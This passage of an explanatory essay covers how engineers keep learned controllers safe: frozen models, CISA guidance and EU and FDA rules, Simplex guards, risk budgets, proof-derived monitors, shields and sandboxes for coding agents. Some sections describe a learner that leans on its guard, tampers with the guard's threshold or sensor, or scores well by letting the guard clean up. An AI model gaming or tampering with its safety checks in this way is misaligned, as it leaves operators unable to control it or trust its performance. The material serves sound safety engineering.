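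It uses a common scheme that divides a plant's networks into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business systems at the top.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI in the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
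| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of data from the plant |

This list covers established and possible uses, and CISA doesn't present it as a set of permissions, but it fits the fixed-model view well. The models nearest the machinery are small and trained beforehand, while language models are typically used in the offices, on exported data.

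The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information that misleads the operators. This wording stops short of a prohibition. It is also unclear which other kinds of AI "such as" covers, because the listed uses for small models at level 1 include maintaining a known safe state, which sounds a lot like a safety decision.

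CISA recommends that the plant push its data out, so that the AI doesn't become a way into the plant. The tank's computer sends its readings to a separate store, preferably over a one-way link, and the model reads them there. A faulty model can then produce a bad forecast, but it has no connection through which to open the inlet. In the usual alternative, an outside system logs in to fetch the data, and that standing connection can also carry data into the plant.

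Many useful jobs need only a model that reads records and gives advice. In one invented example from the guidance, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The maintenance crew does the physical work. If the model makes the kind of error described in the example, someone replaces a part too early.

For jobs that do involve control, the agencies advise plant owners to "limit", but not rule out, active control by AI without a human in the loop, since trouble can escalate before operators notice it. For AI that updates the control logic itself, they recommend adding safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person has to step in.

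How well human approval protects the plant depends on how often decisions are made. The tank network sends a command every second, far too often for a person to approve each one. People can realistically approve a new target level, a new version of the model, or a command outside the normal range. For everything else, the plant relies on the model or on any automatic limits placed on it.

CISA also wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch. For the tank, the fallback could be an ordinary controller that takes over if the level strays too far from the target. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it, so manual fallback may be least reliable in the plants where the model has worked best.

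### How the law treats learning in operation

Lawmakers and regulators have been rather less strict than safety standards about learning during operation. They differ among themselves mainly in whether they examine the finished model, the limits around it, or the procedure for changing it.

European aviation guidance comes closest to the engineers' rule. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist pilots or work in a team with them, but only if developers train the models offline and freeze them before approval. A developer who wanted to certify a system that learns in flight would have no accepted method to follow, although the paper doesn't prohibit such learning.

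The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, allows some learning within limits. Software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component. If it has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer can't certify it without an outside assessor. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that keeps learning. It is less clear whether the term also covers a model that was trained and then frozen. If it does, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor for that model too.

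The robustness rules in Article 15 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The Act doesn't forbid such learning, but it requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a learned program might tell a maintenance crew which pumps to inspect. If it starts by flagging old pumps, the crew inspects those and finds faults only there, and the program learns that only old pumps fail.

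Under Article 43 of the Act, changes that the developer planned in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

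The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed in more detail the idea of approving changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and it issued final guidance for AI in medical devices two years later. When submitting a device, a manufacturer can include a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for collecting data, retraining and testing, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a company could retrain its scan-reading software for a new type of scanner and release the update once it passes the agreed tests.

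The plans can include automatic updates, and updates that differ from one hospital to another. The regulator then approves a procedure for updating the software and never sees most of the versions used with patients. This fits the fixed-model view if each version stays frozen until it has passed its tests. It fits less well if the software installs its own updates based on a score, because safety then depends on how good the score is, and the earlier experiments on score tampering give some reason to worry about that.

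### Learning and competence

All of these rules assume that a system can do a job well after it has stopped learning. This is obviously true of ordinary industrial software. But writers on advanced AI have often imagined a machine that improves itself as it acts, and if great ability required that, a frozen model could not have it.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that this picture confuses the ability to learn with the ability to perform tasks. We call a child intelligent because of what the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. These abilities are hard to separate in people, although one can imagine an expert who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories and still solves problems brilliantly. Software developers routinely separate them. Rewards shape a program during reinforcement learning, but the trained program works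 without receiving any. Each version that a developer releases can be fixed, however capable it is.

Drexler also thought the separation was good engineering. A controller that modified itself on site would learn more slowly and be harder to check. If a thousand plants each have one emergency a year, a controller that learns only from its own plant has one case a year to learn from. Developers who pool the records can train one new model on a thousand cases, test it, and send it to every plant. Because every plant then runs the same version, their operating hours also count towards the same safety record.

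That part of the argument is persuasive because companies wouldn't have to give up performance for safety. But it assumes that the plants are similar and that their owners will share records. The December 2025 guidance warns that such data can reveal a lot about a plant, so some owners will want the learning to stay on site.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that the pattern of training first and deploying afterwards can continue wherever it is useful. Even if developers can keep to this pattern, they may not, because in some markets a product that adapts to each customer will sell better than one that changes only with new releases.

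An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen, so it isn't a fixed model. Its notes need the same treatment as an update, which means somebody has to limit them, test their effects, or wipe them after each job.

Worley, in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, makes a related case in terms of control theory. A closed-loop system receives the results of its actions as input and can adjust, while an open-loop system can't change its plan in response to results. If an open-loop machine makes paperclips too slowly, it continues to do so until somebody improves it, and that person can consider whether it should go faster. A closed-loop machine might speed itself up. Worley would therefore restrict AI that can modify its own behaviour outside a training process that includes a human, and guesses that a moratorium on such systems might make people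 20% safer.

The post lists problems with its own proposal. No real system is completely open-loop, because every machine's actions affect the world it senses. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. A language model with fixed weights can close the loop through its memory. Developers will also keep improving open-loop systems, perhaps until those are dangerous too.

A bigger problem is that "feedback" refers to two different loops. The trained tank network is a closed-loop controller that opens the inlet, reads the new level, and adjusts its next command, but its 776 numbers never change. An open-loop version would let in water for a fixed number of minutes and flood the floor whenever people used less water than usual, so this kind of feedback usually makes controlling machinery safer. The fixed-model view objects to the slower loop, in which results change the rule that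 turns readings into commands.

One reader of the post made much the same complaint from an industrial point of view, pointing out that manufacturers have used neural networks in closed-loop process control since the mid-1990s, with upper and lower limits on how far and how fast each command may change. That is a good reason not to restrict feedback in general. It is a weaker reply to the narrower proposal about systems that rewrite their own behaviour, because the example limits commands, not learning. Another reader objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley more or less agreed, and defended it as a policy for governments that want to reduce AI capabilities.

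On the narrower reading, the argument supports separating the update process from the installed system and having a person approve updates before installation. It doesn't show that approved updates are safe, and some of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved harm by fixed models.

### When a fixed model goes out of date

The most practical objection to the fixed-model view is that conditions keep changing after the model stops learning. Pumps wear out, suppliers change and customers use more water in a hot summer. CISA lists this problem as model drift, in which a model can become less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data or when the plant changes its production process. A fixed controller can therefore become dangerous even if nobody alters it, while one that kept learning might have adapted.

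Defenders of fixed models reply that engineers should update them in stages. The engineers collect new data from the plant, retrain the model elsewhere and test it in a simulator, then on more realistic equipment with actual controllers connected. They move it into the plant for further tests only after these steps. The IET's idea of a separate learning system also fits this process, because a candidate model can receive live readings and compute commands that are not sent to the plant, and engineers can compare those commands with the installed model's.

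Whether this is good enough depends on how fast conditions change compared with how long retraining and testing take. Suppose sediment builds up in the tank's supply pipe, and each month the level settles another 0.02 below the target because the network doesn't compensate. With a tolerance of 0.1, a model lasts five months from the day engineers collected its training data. A model that takes two months to retrain and test has three useful months left when they install it, and one that takes five months has none.

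More careful testing therefore shortens the model's useful life, and each update makes part of the previous version's operating record inapplicable. Engineers can reduce these problems by training on a wide range of conditions from the start, including more sediment than the pipes now contain. They can also keep changes small enough that most of the old evidence still applies. The IET thinks lighter re-checking may become possible once there is more evidence from real applications, but it doesn't specify how much lighter.

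Staged updates look adequate for drift over months, and they let somebody notice if the new data are wrong. A learner that adapted on its own might learn to rely on a failing sensor's readings. In that case, a frozen model and an alarm would be better for the plant than adaptation.

No update schedule helps with a change that takes minutes, such as a burst pipe. Instead, the plant falls back to conventional control when it detects that the model is outside its tested range. This works for a water tank, which conventional controllers have long been able to manage. It works less well where a company adopted a learned model because nothing else could do the job. The IET mentions new kinds of combustion chamber that engineers can't fully instrument without disturbing what happens inside, and for one of those the only fallback may be to shut it down. An operator can usually accept a shutdown on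 the ground, but an aircraft whose handling changes in flight, for instance after wing damage, has to keep flying with whatever controller it has.

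## The view that a learner may act if a verified guard can overrule it

A controller that adapts in flight could help a damaged aircraft, provided something limits the harm it can do while adapting. Supporters of this view let the learner send commands to the real machine. They focus on verifying a much smaller program, the guard, which checks each command and can replace it.

A guard also changes the comparison with untrained users. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a pump that lets hospital patients dose themselves with painkillers after surgery. The drug can kill, and nobody can verify a patient. The hospital therefore needs a pump that stays safe whatever the patient presses, for instance by blocking a dose requested too soon after the last one, and it doesn't test patients on pharmacology before they use it. If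 such a guard works, users needn't prove they are competent before being allowed to act, because the safety argument doesn't depend on their competence.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The design, known as Simplex, dates from 1994. According to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), engineers first proposed it as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

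Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they add simple safeguards. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but can't change, add or delete any. A checker goes through the result once to see whether it is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

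Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's answer is that the guard doesn't need to know. It only needs to know whether the backup controller could still rescue the system after the command. Each control cycle then goes like this:

1. The unverified controller reads the state of the machine and proposes a command.
2. The guard works out what state the command could lead to.
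3. If the backup controller could still recover from that state, the guard lets the command through, even if it looks odd.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over, and it keeps control until the machine is well inside the safe range.

The guard therefore has to act at the last point where recovery is possible, which comes some way before the system breaks a safety limit. A car ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything, but at motorway speed no backup controller can prevent the crash.

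Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify for the arrangement to work. Faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the guard or the backup, the simple parts must run on time, and the backup must work despite every fault the engineers assumed could occur. None of these is a property of the complex controller, so in principle it doesn't matter whether that controller is fixed or still learning.

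The Boeing 777's flight controls had a similar arrangement. Its normal control software was new and complicated, while the secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller could handle.

### Working out when the guard must act

A larger tank than the one in the tutorial might have a limit of 10 m. The level rises by at most 0.5 m a minute, the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close, and the guard checks the level every half minute. The backup controller closes the valve.

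In the worst case, the level is just under the guard's threshold at one check and the learner then opens the valve fully. Half a minute passes before the next check, and the level rises by 0.25 m. The guard now orders the valve to close, which takes 2 minutes, and the level rises by up to another 1 m. The guard must therefore take over at

10 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 2) = 8.75 m.

This is deliberately pessimistic because it treats the valve as fully open until it is fully shut. If the flow falls evenly as the valve closes, only 0.5 m enters during those 2 minutes and the threshold could be 9.25 m. Engineers would have to show that the valve behaves like that before using the extra half metre.

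A guard that also reads the proposed command can be less strict. If a command would raise the level by r metres a minute, the guard can accept it at level x as long as x + 2.5r is no more than 10. A slow fill of 0.1 m a minute could then continue up to 9.75 m.

This all assumes that the level rises by at most 0.5 m a minute. If someone fits a stronger pump upstream, and the level can rise by 0.6 m a minute, a guard that still acts at 8.75 m lets the water reach 8.75 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 10.25 m. The tank then overflows even though every part of the guard works as verified. The threshold would need to be 8.5 m at that rate, and 7.5 m at 1 m a minute. If the valve becomes stiff and takes 3 minutes to close, the threshold would need to be 8.25 m even at the original rate.

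### Noisy systems and a budget for risk

The tank calculation uses a worst case, but many systems have no useful one. Random disturbances can in theory be of any size, so a guard that allowed only actions certain to be safe would never let the learner do anything. The Safe-visor design in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) limits the probability of harm instead.

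The engineers choose ρ, the highest acceptable probability that the system leaves its safe range within a set period. They also compute a "safety advisor", a policy that keeps this probability as low as possible and does nothing else. At every step, a supervisor multiplies two numbers:

- the probability of having stayed safe so far, which is the product of (1 − the chance of leaving the safe range) over all the steps already taken
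- the probability of staying safe until the end of the period if the system carries out the proposed command now and follows the advisor from then on.

The supervisor accepts the command only if the product is at least 1 − ρ. Each risky step therefore reduces how much risk the learner can take later. Suppose ρ is 1% and the steps so far give 0.996. A command with a future safety of 0.995 passes because the product is 0.991, but one with 0.993 fails because the product is 0.989. Zhong and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model of the system, this rule keeps the total probability of harm below ρ.

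They tested it by simulating two systems a million times each. In one, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21°C for 6 hours while it was −1°C outside, and the unverified controller never turned the heater on. In the other, a traffic light had to keep a stretch of road from filling up for more than 13 hours, and the unverified controller switched between red and green regardless of the traffic.

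| | Room temperature | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target for runs that stay safe | 99% | 99.95% |
| Unverified controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| With Safe-visor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Safety advisor alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Commands accepted from the unverified controller | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Both results are only just above the target, as they should be if the supervisor uses nearly all of its budget. Each check took about 33 millionths of a second. The unverified controllers were deliberately made very bad, so the experiment shows that the guard can contain a bad controller but not how much good work a decent one could do under it.

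The length of the period also matters. A 1% chance of failure in every 6 hours allows about 15 failures a year, which is fine if a failure means a chilly room but far too many for a chemical plant. The traffic target allows about one failure every three years.

The original guarantee applied to a model that divided the room's temperature range into 2,000 small steps, and the proof didn't cover the error this introduced. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) accounts for that error and extends the method to more complicated safety rules. The room has one variable, but a system with three at the same resolution would have 8 billion combinations of values, so the newer version can also work with a simplified model that has fewer variables.

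### Guards that come from a proof

Engineers can easily work out a threshold like 8.75 m by hand, but a rule for a car or an aircraft is easy to get subtly wrong. ModelPlex, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, generates the checks from a mathematical proof. Engineers describe the machine as a program that includes the controller's possible choices and the equations of motion. They then prove, in software that checks every step, that no sequence of those choices leads to an unsafe state. ModelPlex derives two tests from this proof that run on the real machine.

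The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers the proposed command. For the tank, this means that x + 2.5r is at most 10. The *model monitor* tests whether the machine has just behaved as the equations predict. For the tank, this means that the level has risen by no more than 0.25 m since the last check.

The model monitor improves on plain Simplex because it can detect that the assumed 0.5 m a minute is wrong. If the stronger pump first runs at full power when the tank is half empty, the level rises by 0.3 m in half a minute and the guard can raise the alarm well before the tank is full. If the pump first runs at full power when the level is 8.74 m, the alarm comes at 9.04 m. The level then rises another 1.2 m while the valve closes, so the tank still overflows.

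*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) puts a learner inside these monitors. As long as the model monitor finds no discrepancy, the learner may choose only commands that pass the controller monitor. It can explore freely among these, since a proof usually shows that many commands are safe but not which is best. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system then stays safe during and after learning if the model describes the environment accurately. This result is the clearest theoretical support for letting a program learn while it operates.

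When the model monitor finds a discrepancy, their algorithm lifts the restriction and lets the learner try anything, because outside the modelled conditions an action that is safe in the model may be dangerous and a forbidden one may be the way to safety. They also turn the monitors into a score that rewards the learner for returning to modelled conditions. In preliminary experiments with a simple model of cruise control, the restricted learner found safe behaviour faster than an unrestricted one, and the extra score reduced the number of unsafe states outside the modelled conditions.

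Whether lifting the restriction is wise depends on the machine. Closing the inlet is a good idea in almost any condition a water tank can reach, so the tank's guard should do that. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes how ModelPlex can also work this way, with a veto that leads to a safe fallback. For a car sliding on ice, no fixed command is always safe, so the case for improvising is stronger.

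Platzer also explains why engineers would rather check a learned program's commands than verify the program itself. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses a computer-optimised decision table that would have had about half a trillion cases if written as a program. The verification team instead proved general rules about safe advice and dealt with the table separately.

### Shields and barrier functions

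Some safety rules concern the order of events and not just a level, such as "after an alarm, keep the valve shut until someone has reset it". Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen, and have a computer generate a guard from them, called a shield.

The computer treats the task as a game between the controller and everything the controller can't influence. It begins with all states that don't break the rule and removes any from which the controller can't guarantee staying in the set for one more step. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

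In the tank example, each step lasts half a minute and raises the level by 0.25 m unless the valve is shut. The computer starts with every level up to 10 m. In the first round, it rules out levels above 9.75 m with the valve open, because one more step would flood the floor. The next rounds lower this limit to 9.5, 9.25 and finally 9 m, where a valve that begins to close shuts just in time. The valve may therefore be left open for another step only at levels up to 8.75 m, which matches the hand calculation. The computer could also find the limit for rules that are too laborious to work out by hand.

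Shields fit systems with a limited number of separate states. A machine that moves smoothly through a continuous range needs a coarser approximation or a different method, and control barrier functions are a popular one. The engineers look for a function b that is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. The guard then requires that

db/dt ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but only ever more slowly, so it doesn't cross. If the learner's command breaks this condition, the guard looks for the closest command that satisfies it.

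In the tank, b can be the remaining margin, 10 − x. With α at 0.4 per minute, the level may rise by at most 0.4 × (10 − x) metres a minute. That permits the full 0.5 at 8.75 m, 0.2 at 9.5 m and nothing at 10 m. The guard starts to intervene at the same level as before, but it turns the valve down gradually and never replaces the learner. The valve can close fast enough, because the permitted rate shrinks by at most 0.2 metres a minute each minute and the valve can reduce the actual rate by 0.25.

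Verifying the guard is easy to forget, and for complicated machines it takes most of the work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators as an open problem. They add that the search for the closest safe command can fail or take too long, and that a machine near the edge of its safe region may switch rapidly between corrected and uncorrected commands, which wears out the actuators.

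Another design blends the learner's commands with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. This makes the handover more gradual than a sudden switch, but the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands can send the vehicle straight into it.

### Keeping the guard out of reach

All these designs assume that the learner can't alter the guard. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the two on separate computers, but a small robot may not have the space or power for both computers. Nesti and colleagues divided one computer in two with a hypervisor, a small program that runs underneath the operating systems and controls which hardware each can use.

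One half, the "rich" domain, runs Linux and the neural network, and the researchers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The "safe" domain reads the sensors, runs the guard and the backup controller, and sends commands to the motors. The network has no connection to the motors. It reads measurements from one shared area of memory, which it cannot write to, and writes its proposed command to another. The safe domain reads the proposal and decides what to do with it. If no new proposal arrives in time, the guard can treat this as a failure too.

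One test of this used a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. From the angles and speeds, the guard computes a number that is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. The guard switches to the backup at 1 and returns control to the network only below 0.1, so that control doesn't keep switching between them. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard enough, the network began to lose control, and the backup restored the balance. The longest delay between sending a measurement to the network and receiving its command was 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds available.

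In the other test, a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s drove along a corridor. The guard slowed it down near walls and stopped it when something was very close. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers then imitated an attack on the rich domain that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the guard limited its speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

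The rover's guard used only a laser scanner, while the network also had a camera. This independence matters for the same reason as the tank's separate float switch. Extra copies of the same network wouldn't provide it, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out this weakness of ordinary redundancy when the components are learned.

The demonstrations used two machines, and three of the seven researchers own shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. The simulated attack raised the speed of the commands but didn't try to break through the partition, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a guard can handle bad commands, but weaker evidence that the partition would stop a program in the rich domain from trying to reach the guard and succeeding, though this is hardly a concern for a pendulum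 network of 769 numbers.

Neither network was learning at the time. Both had been trained in a simulator, and although Nesti and colleagues mention training on the real machine as a benefit of the design, they didn't try it. Much of the evidence for guards likewise comes from fixed models or deliberately faulty controllers, so applying it to a learning program depends on Sha's argument that the guard works the same way whatever controller it oversees.

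### When the model is wrong

That argument is sound up to a point, but the guard has to predict what the machine will do. Jäger and colleagues ran the best test of how much this matters. Their wheeled robot follows a path and must stay within 1 m of it, as a parcel robot would on a pavement. They computed in advance the positions and directions from which each of two backup controllers could bring the robot back, which took about 100 minutes per controller. Then they injected a fault that reversed the main controller's steering and left the guard to correct for it.

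In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the guard only had to look one step (a twentieth of a second) ahead. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed further than 0.98 m. The next simulation added wheel slip and noisy sensors, and the tests then moved to the real robot.

| How far ahead the guard looked | Largest deviation in the realistic simulation | Largest deviation of the real robot |
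| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A guard that worked perfectly in the model let the real robot stray more than 11 m from its path. The realistic simulation had indicated this problem but suggested that 10 steps would be enough, and on the robot they were not quite enough. The failures at 10 steps occurred when the guard could switch between both backup controllers, an addition meant to improve results.

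With 15 steps the robot stayed inside the limit in every test. The guard also worked with a real learned controller, a network trained to imitate good driving. Looking 12 steps ahead, it kept the deviations in the reported results to about 0.4 m and took over for around a second at most. Its decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average, so the extra caution added almost no computing time.

The result is encouraging, but the safety did not come from the proof alone. The researchers found the right look-ahead by experiment, and a different floor or a worn tyre could change it. If an 11 m mistake during testing would be unacceptable, a machine would need a very good simulator or a very generous margin.

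Platzer makes the same point with a bouncing ball. One can prove that the ball never rises above its starting height using a model in which it loses no speed when it bounces. Any real ball does lose speed, so it violates both monitors derived from that model. The monitors correctly exposed the bad assumption, but in a working plant a guard like this would raise the alarm at every bounce.

One remedy is to give the guard several models. Platzer describes later work with Fulton in which the learner may take only actions that are safe under every model not yet ruled out, and the system discards a model when its predictions fail. For the tank, one model could assume that a fully open valve raises the level by 0.5 m a minute, and another that it raises the level by 0.6 m. The guard would act at 8.5 m until a short burst of full inflow, at a low level, showed which model was right. This works as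 long as at least one model is correct.

The damaged aircraft is a hard case for a guard as well. The designers calculated what the backup controller could recover from with an intact wing. After the damage, that calculation may be as out of date as the fixed controller.

### Knowing what counts as unsafe

A guard also needs a definition of the states to avoid. For the tank, this is a single number. For the rover, it was a set of distances that the researchers adjusted by trial and error. They kept the side distances small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor 2 m wide.

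In traffic, the same error can be harmless or fatal depending on the circumstances. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, which doesn't matter if the car keeps its distance. They therefore train another network to forecast a safety measure, such as how far a taxiing aircraft will soon be from the runway centreline, rather than check whether the learned component is right. They act on the pessimistic end of the forecast.

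Their forecasts were accurate enough to be useful in simulated taxiing and driving. But such a guard is itself a learned model, so someone has to establish when to trust it, with all the testing difficulties of the fixed-model view. It may well be better than no guard, but it can't give the assurance Sha had in mind, which came from the guard being simple.

Where a simple guard is possible, it doesn't have to ensure safety alone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats guards as a complement to testing and verification before installation, useful mainly because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified. The guard uses thresholds taken from the tests and covers some of what they missed.

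### Learners that lean on the guard

A learner that trains behind a guard gets immediate feedback when it chooses a bad action. Without the guard, it gets that feedback only when a disaster happens, and must then work out which of many earlier actions caused it. Platzer reports that the immediate feedback speeds up learning considerably.

He also concedes that the learner may come to rely too much on the guard. In the tank example, if the learner is not penalized for a veto, nothing trains it to slow the inflow as the tank fills. It can leave the inlet wide open and let the guard close it every time. The score still looks fine, and the level never passes 10 m as long as the valve works.

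But the valve can fail. At the earlier failure rate of one in fifty, a controller that relies on it every hour floods the floor about 175 times a year. The learner would also be dangerous if someone moved it to a plant without a guard, because it has never had to learn where the limit is.

Platzer's remedy is to let the learner explore beyond the guard's limits in a simulator and find out what happens there. The alternative is to train the learner without a guard and add one only on installation. This keeps it from learning to rely on the guard, but it may perform worse once installed because it was never overruled in training.

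Engineers could also penalize the learner for every veto. In the tank, this would probably work well if the learner can't reach the guard's threshold or sensor. If it can, it has much the same reason to tamper with them as the operators at Taum Sauk had to tamper with their probes. Engineers should count the vetoes in any case, because a rising number is an early sign that the learner is getting worse or that the plant has changed.

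A cautious guard also wastes some of the learner's ability, which creates pressure to make the guard intervene less. Some versions of Simplex try to reduce needless takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* describes one, Neural Simplex, that passes a limited amount of information from the safe controller back to the complex one. This is sensible, but it makes the guard and the learner slightly less separate, and each such improvement adds something to verify.

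### Tanks and command lines

The tank is suited to a guard in almost every respect. A few numbers describe its state completely, and the unsafe states are those with a water level above 10 m. The level changes slowly and predictably. Every command is a single number, and closing the valve is nearly always safe. Data centre cooling is similar, since engineers can state its limits as temperatures.

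An agent with a command line has hardly any of these properties. Its "state" includes the files on the computer, the accounts it can use, and whatever it can reach over the network. A command to delete a folder may be routine tidying or may destroy a year's work, depending on what is in the folder and whether anyone has a copy. A series of commands can do harm even if each one looks harmless. Nobody can write equations for what happens next, so the guard can't calculate when it has to step in.

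There is no obvious backup controller either. Stopping the agent is the nearest equivalent to closing the valve. It limits further damage but doesn't restore a deleted database, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, and compares it directly with Simplex and shields. The gate can strictly enforce the procedure for admitting a change. Whether the change is sensible is a judgement about meaning, so the gate can give only probabilistic assurance of that, which depends on how well its judgements are calibrated. This resembles Safe-visor's risk budget, but without a model of the plant from which to calculate the probabilities.

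Some limits on an agent's work can be defined exactly. A simple program can enforce a spending limit, or block changes to a protected folder, without understanding what the agent is trying to do. Engineers can also make some actions recoverable that otherwise wouldn't be. A guard that requires a fresh backup before every deletion leaves room to correct a mistake, much as the last metre and a quarter does in the tank. This doesn't help with an email that has already been sent.

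## The view that sandboxes and permission limits should confine the learner

Nobody can list the unsafe states for an agent that writes and runs code, but we can often list what its job requires. An agent repairing a failing test in the water tank's control software needs to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It doesn't need the plant's passwords or a connection to the inlet valve. Security engineers would put it on a computer where it can do those three things and very little else. Its mistakes, including kinds nobody thought of, then stay on that computer.

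A sandbox suits a learner particularly well because it limits the damage from exploration without anyone having to predict which commands are bad. If the learner deletes every file it can find, the operators throw the sandbox away and start another.

Most agents begin with far more access than this. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a coding agent, once installed, has access to its user's files, credentials and network connection, and also reads text written by strangers. That reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no access. Narrowing an agent's access is harder than narrowing that of ordinary software, which has one purpose, so somebody can write its permissions once. A language model can act as almost any program, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it, so its permissions have to depend on the task.

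### Building a sandbox

The layer with the least overhead limits a single running program, or process. Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for anything that involves files, memory or devices, and the kernel can refuse some of their requests. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux tool that limits processes this way and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, which matters if an agent keeps running scripts that last 50 milliseconds. The tool can hold back a script's changes to files until somebody decides whether to keep them. Process limits stop a script from reading outside its folder, but they don't help if the rules contain a mistake or the kernel has a fault, because the script still sends requests directly to that kernel.

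A container gives a group of programs its own files, list of processes and network settings, so that they can't see the rest of the machine. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug therefore affects all of them. A tool called gVisor reduces this risk by putting a substitute kernel between the containers and the shared one, which slows programs down.

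A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with a kernel of its own. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, which many agent sandboxes now use, keeps this software small by imitating only a few devices. It starts in a few hundred milliseconds, so every job can have a new virtual machine. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon runs its cloud customers' code this way. A program could still reach beyond the virtual machine through a fault in Firecracker, a folder that the real computer shares with the virtual one, or anything the virtual machine can contact.

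Separate hardware also removes the shared processor, and leaving it without a network cable removes the route to the internet. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warn in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that this isolation does not protect the tests, the monitors or the hardware itself from a program running on the same computer.

If the agent needs a network, its traffic can go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that refuses every address not on a list. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested coding agents with a list of 205 internet domains that programmers commonly use. However, an approved site may accept uploads. The proxy in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) checks the site's name and leaves the encrypted contents unread, which protects privacy but means the proxy can't distinguish uploads from downloads.

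None of these layers helps much if the sandbox contains an administrator's password. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. *Tracekit Box* keeps the real credential out of the sandbox. The agent holds a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to particular sites, so a leaked placeholder is useless to a thief. The agent can still misuse its access while it has it, and could delete a database within ten minutes.

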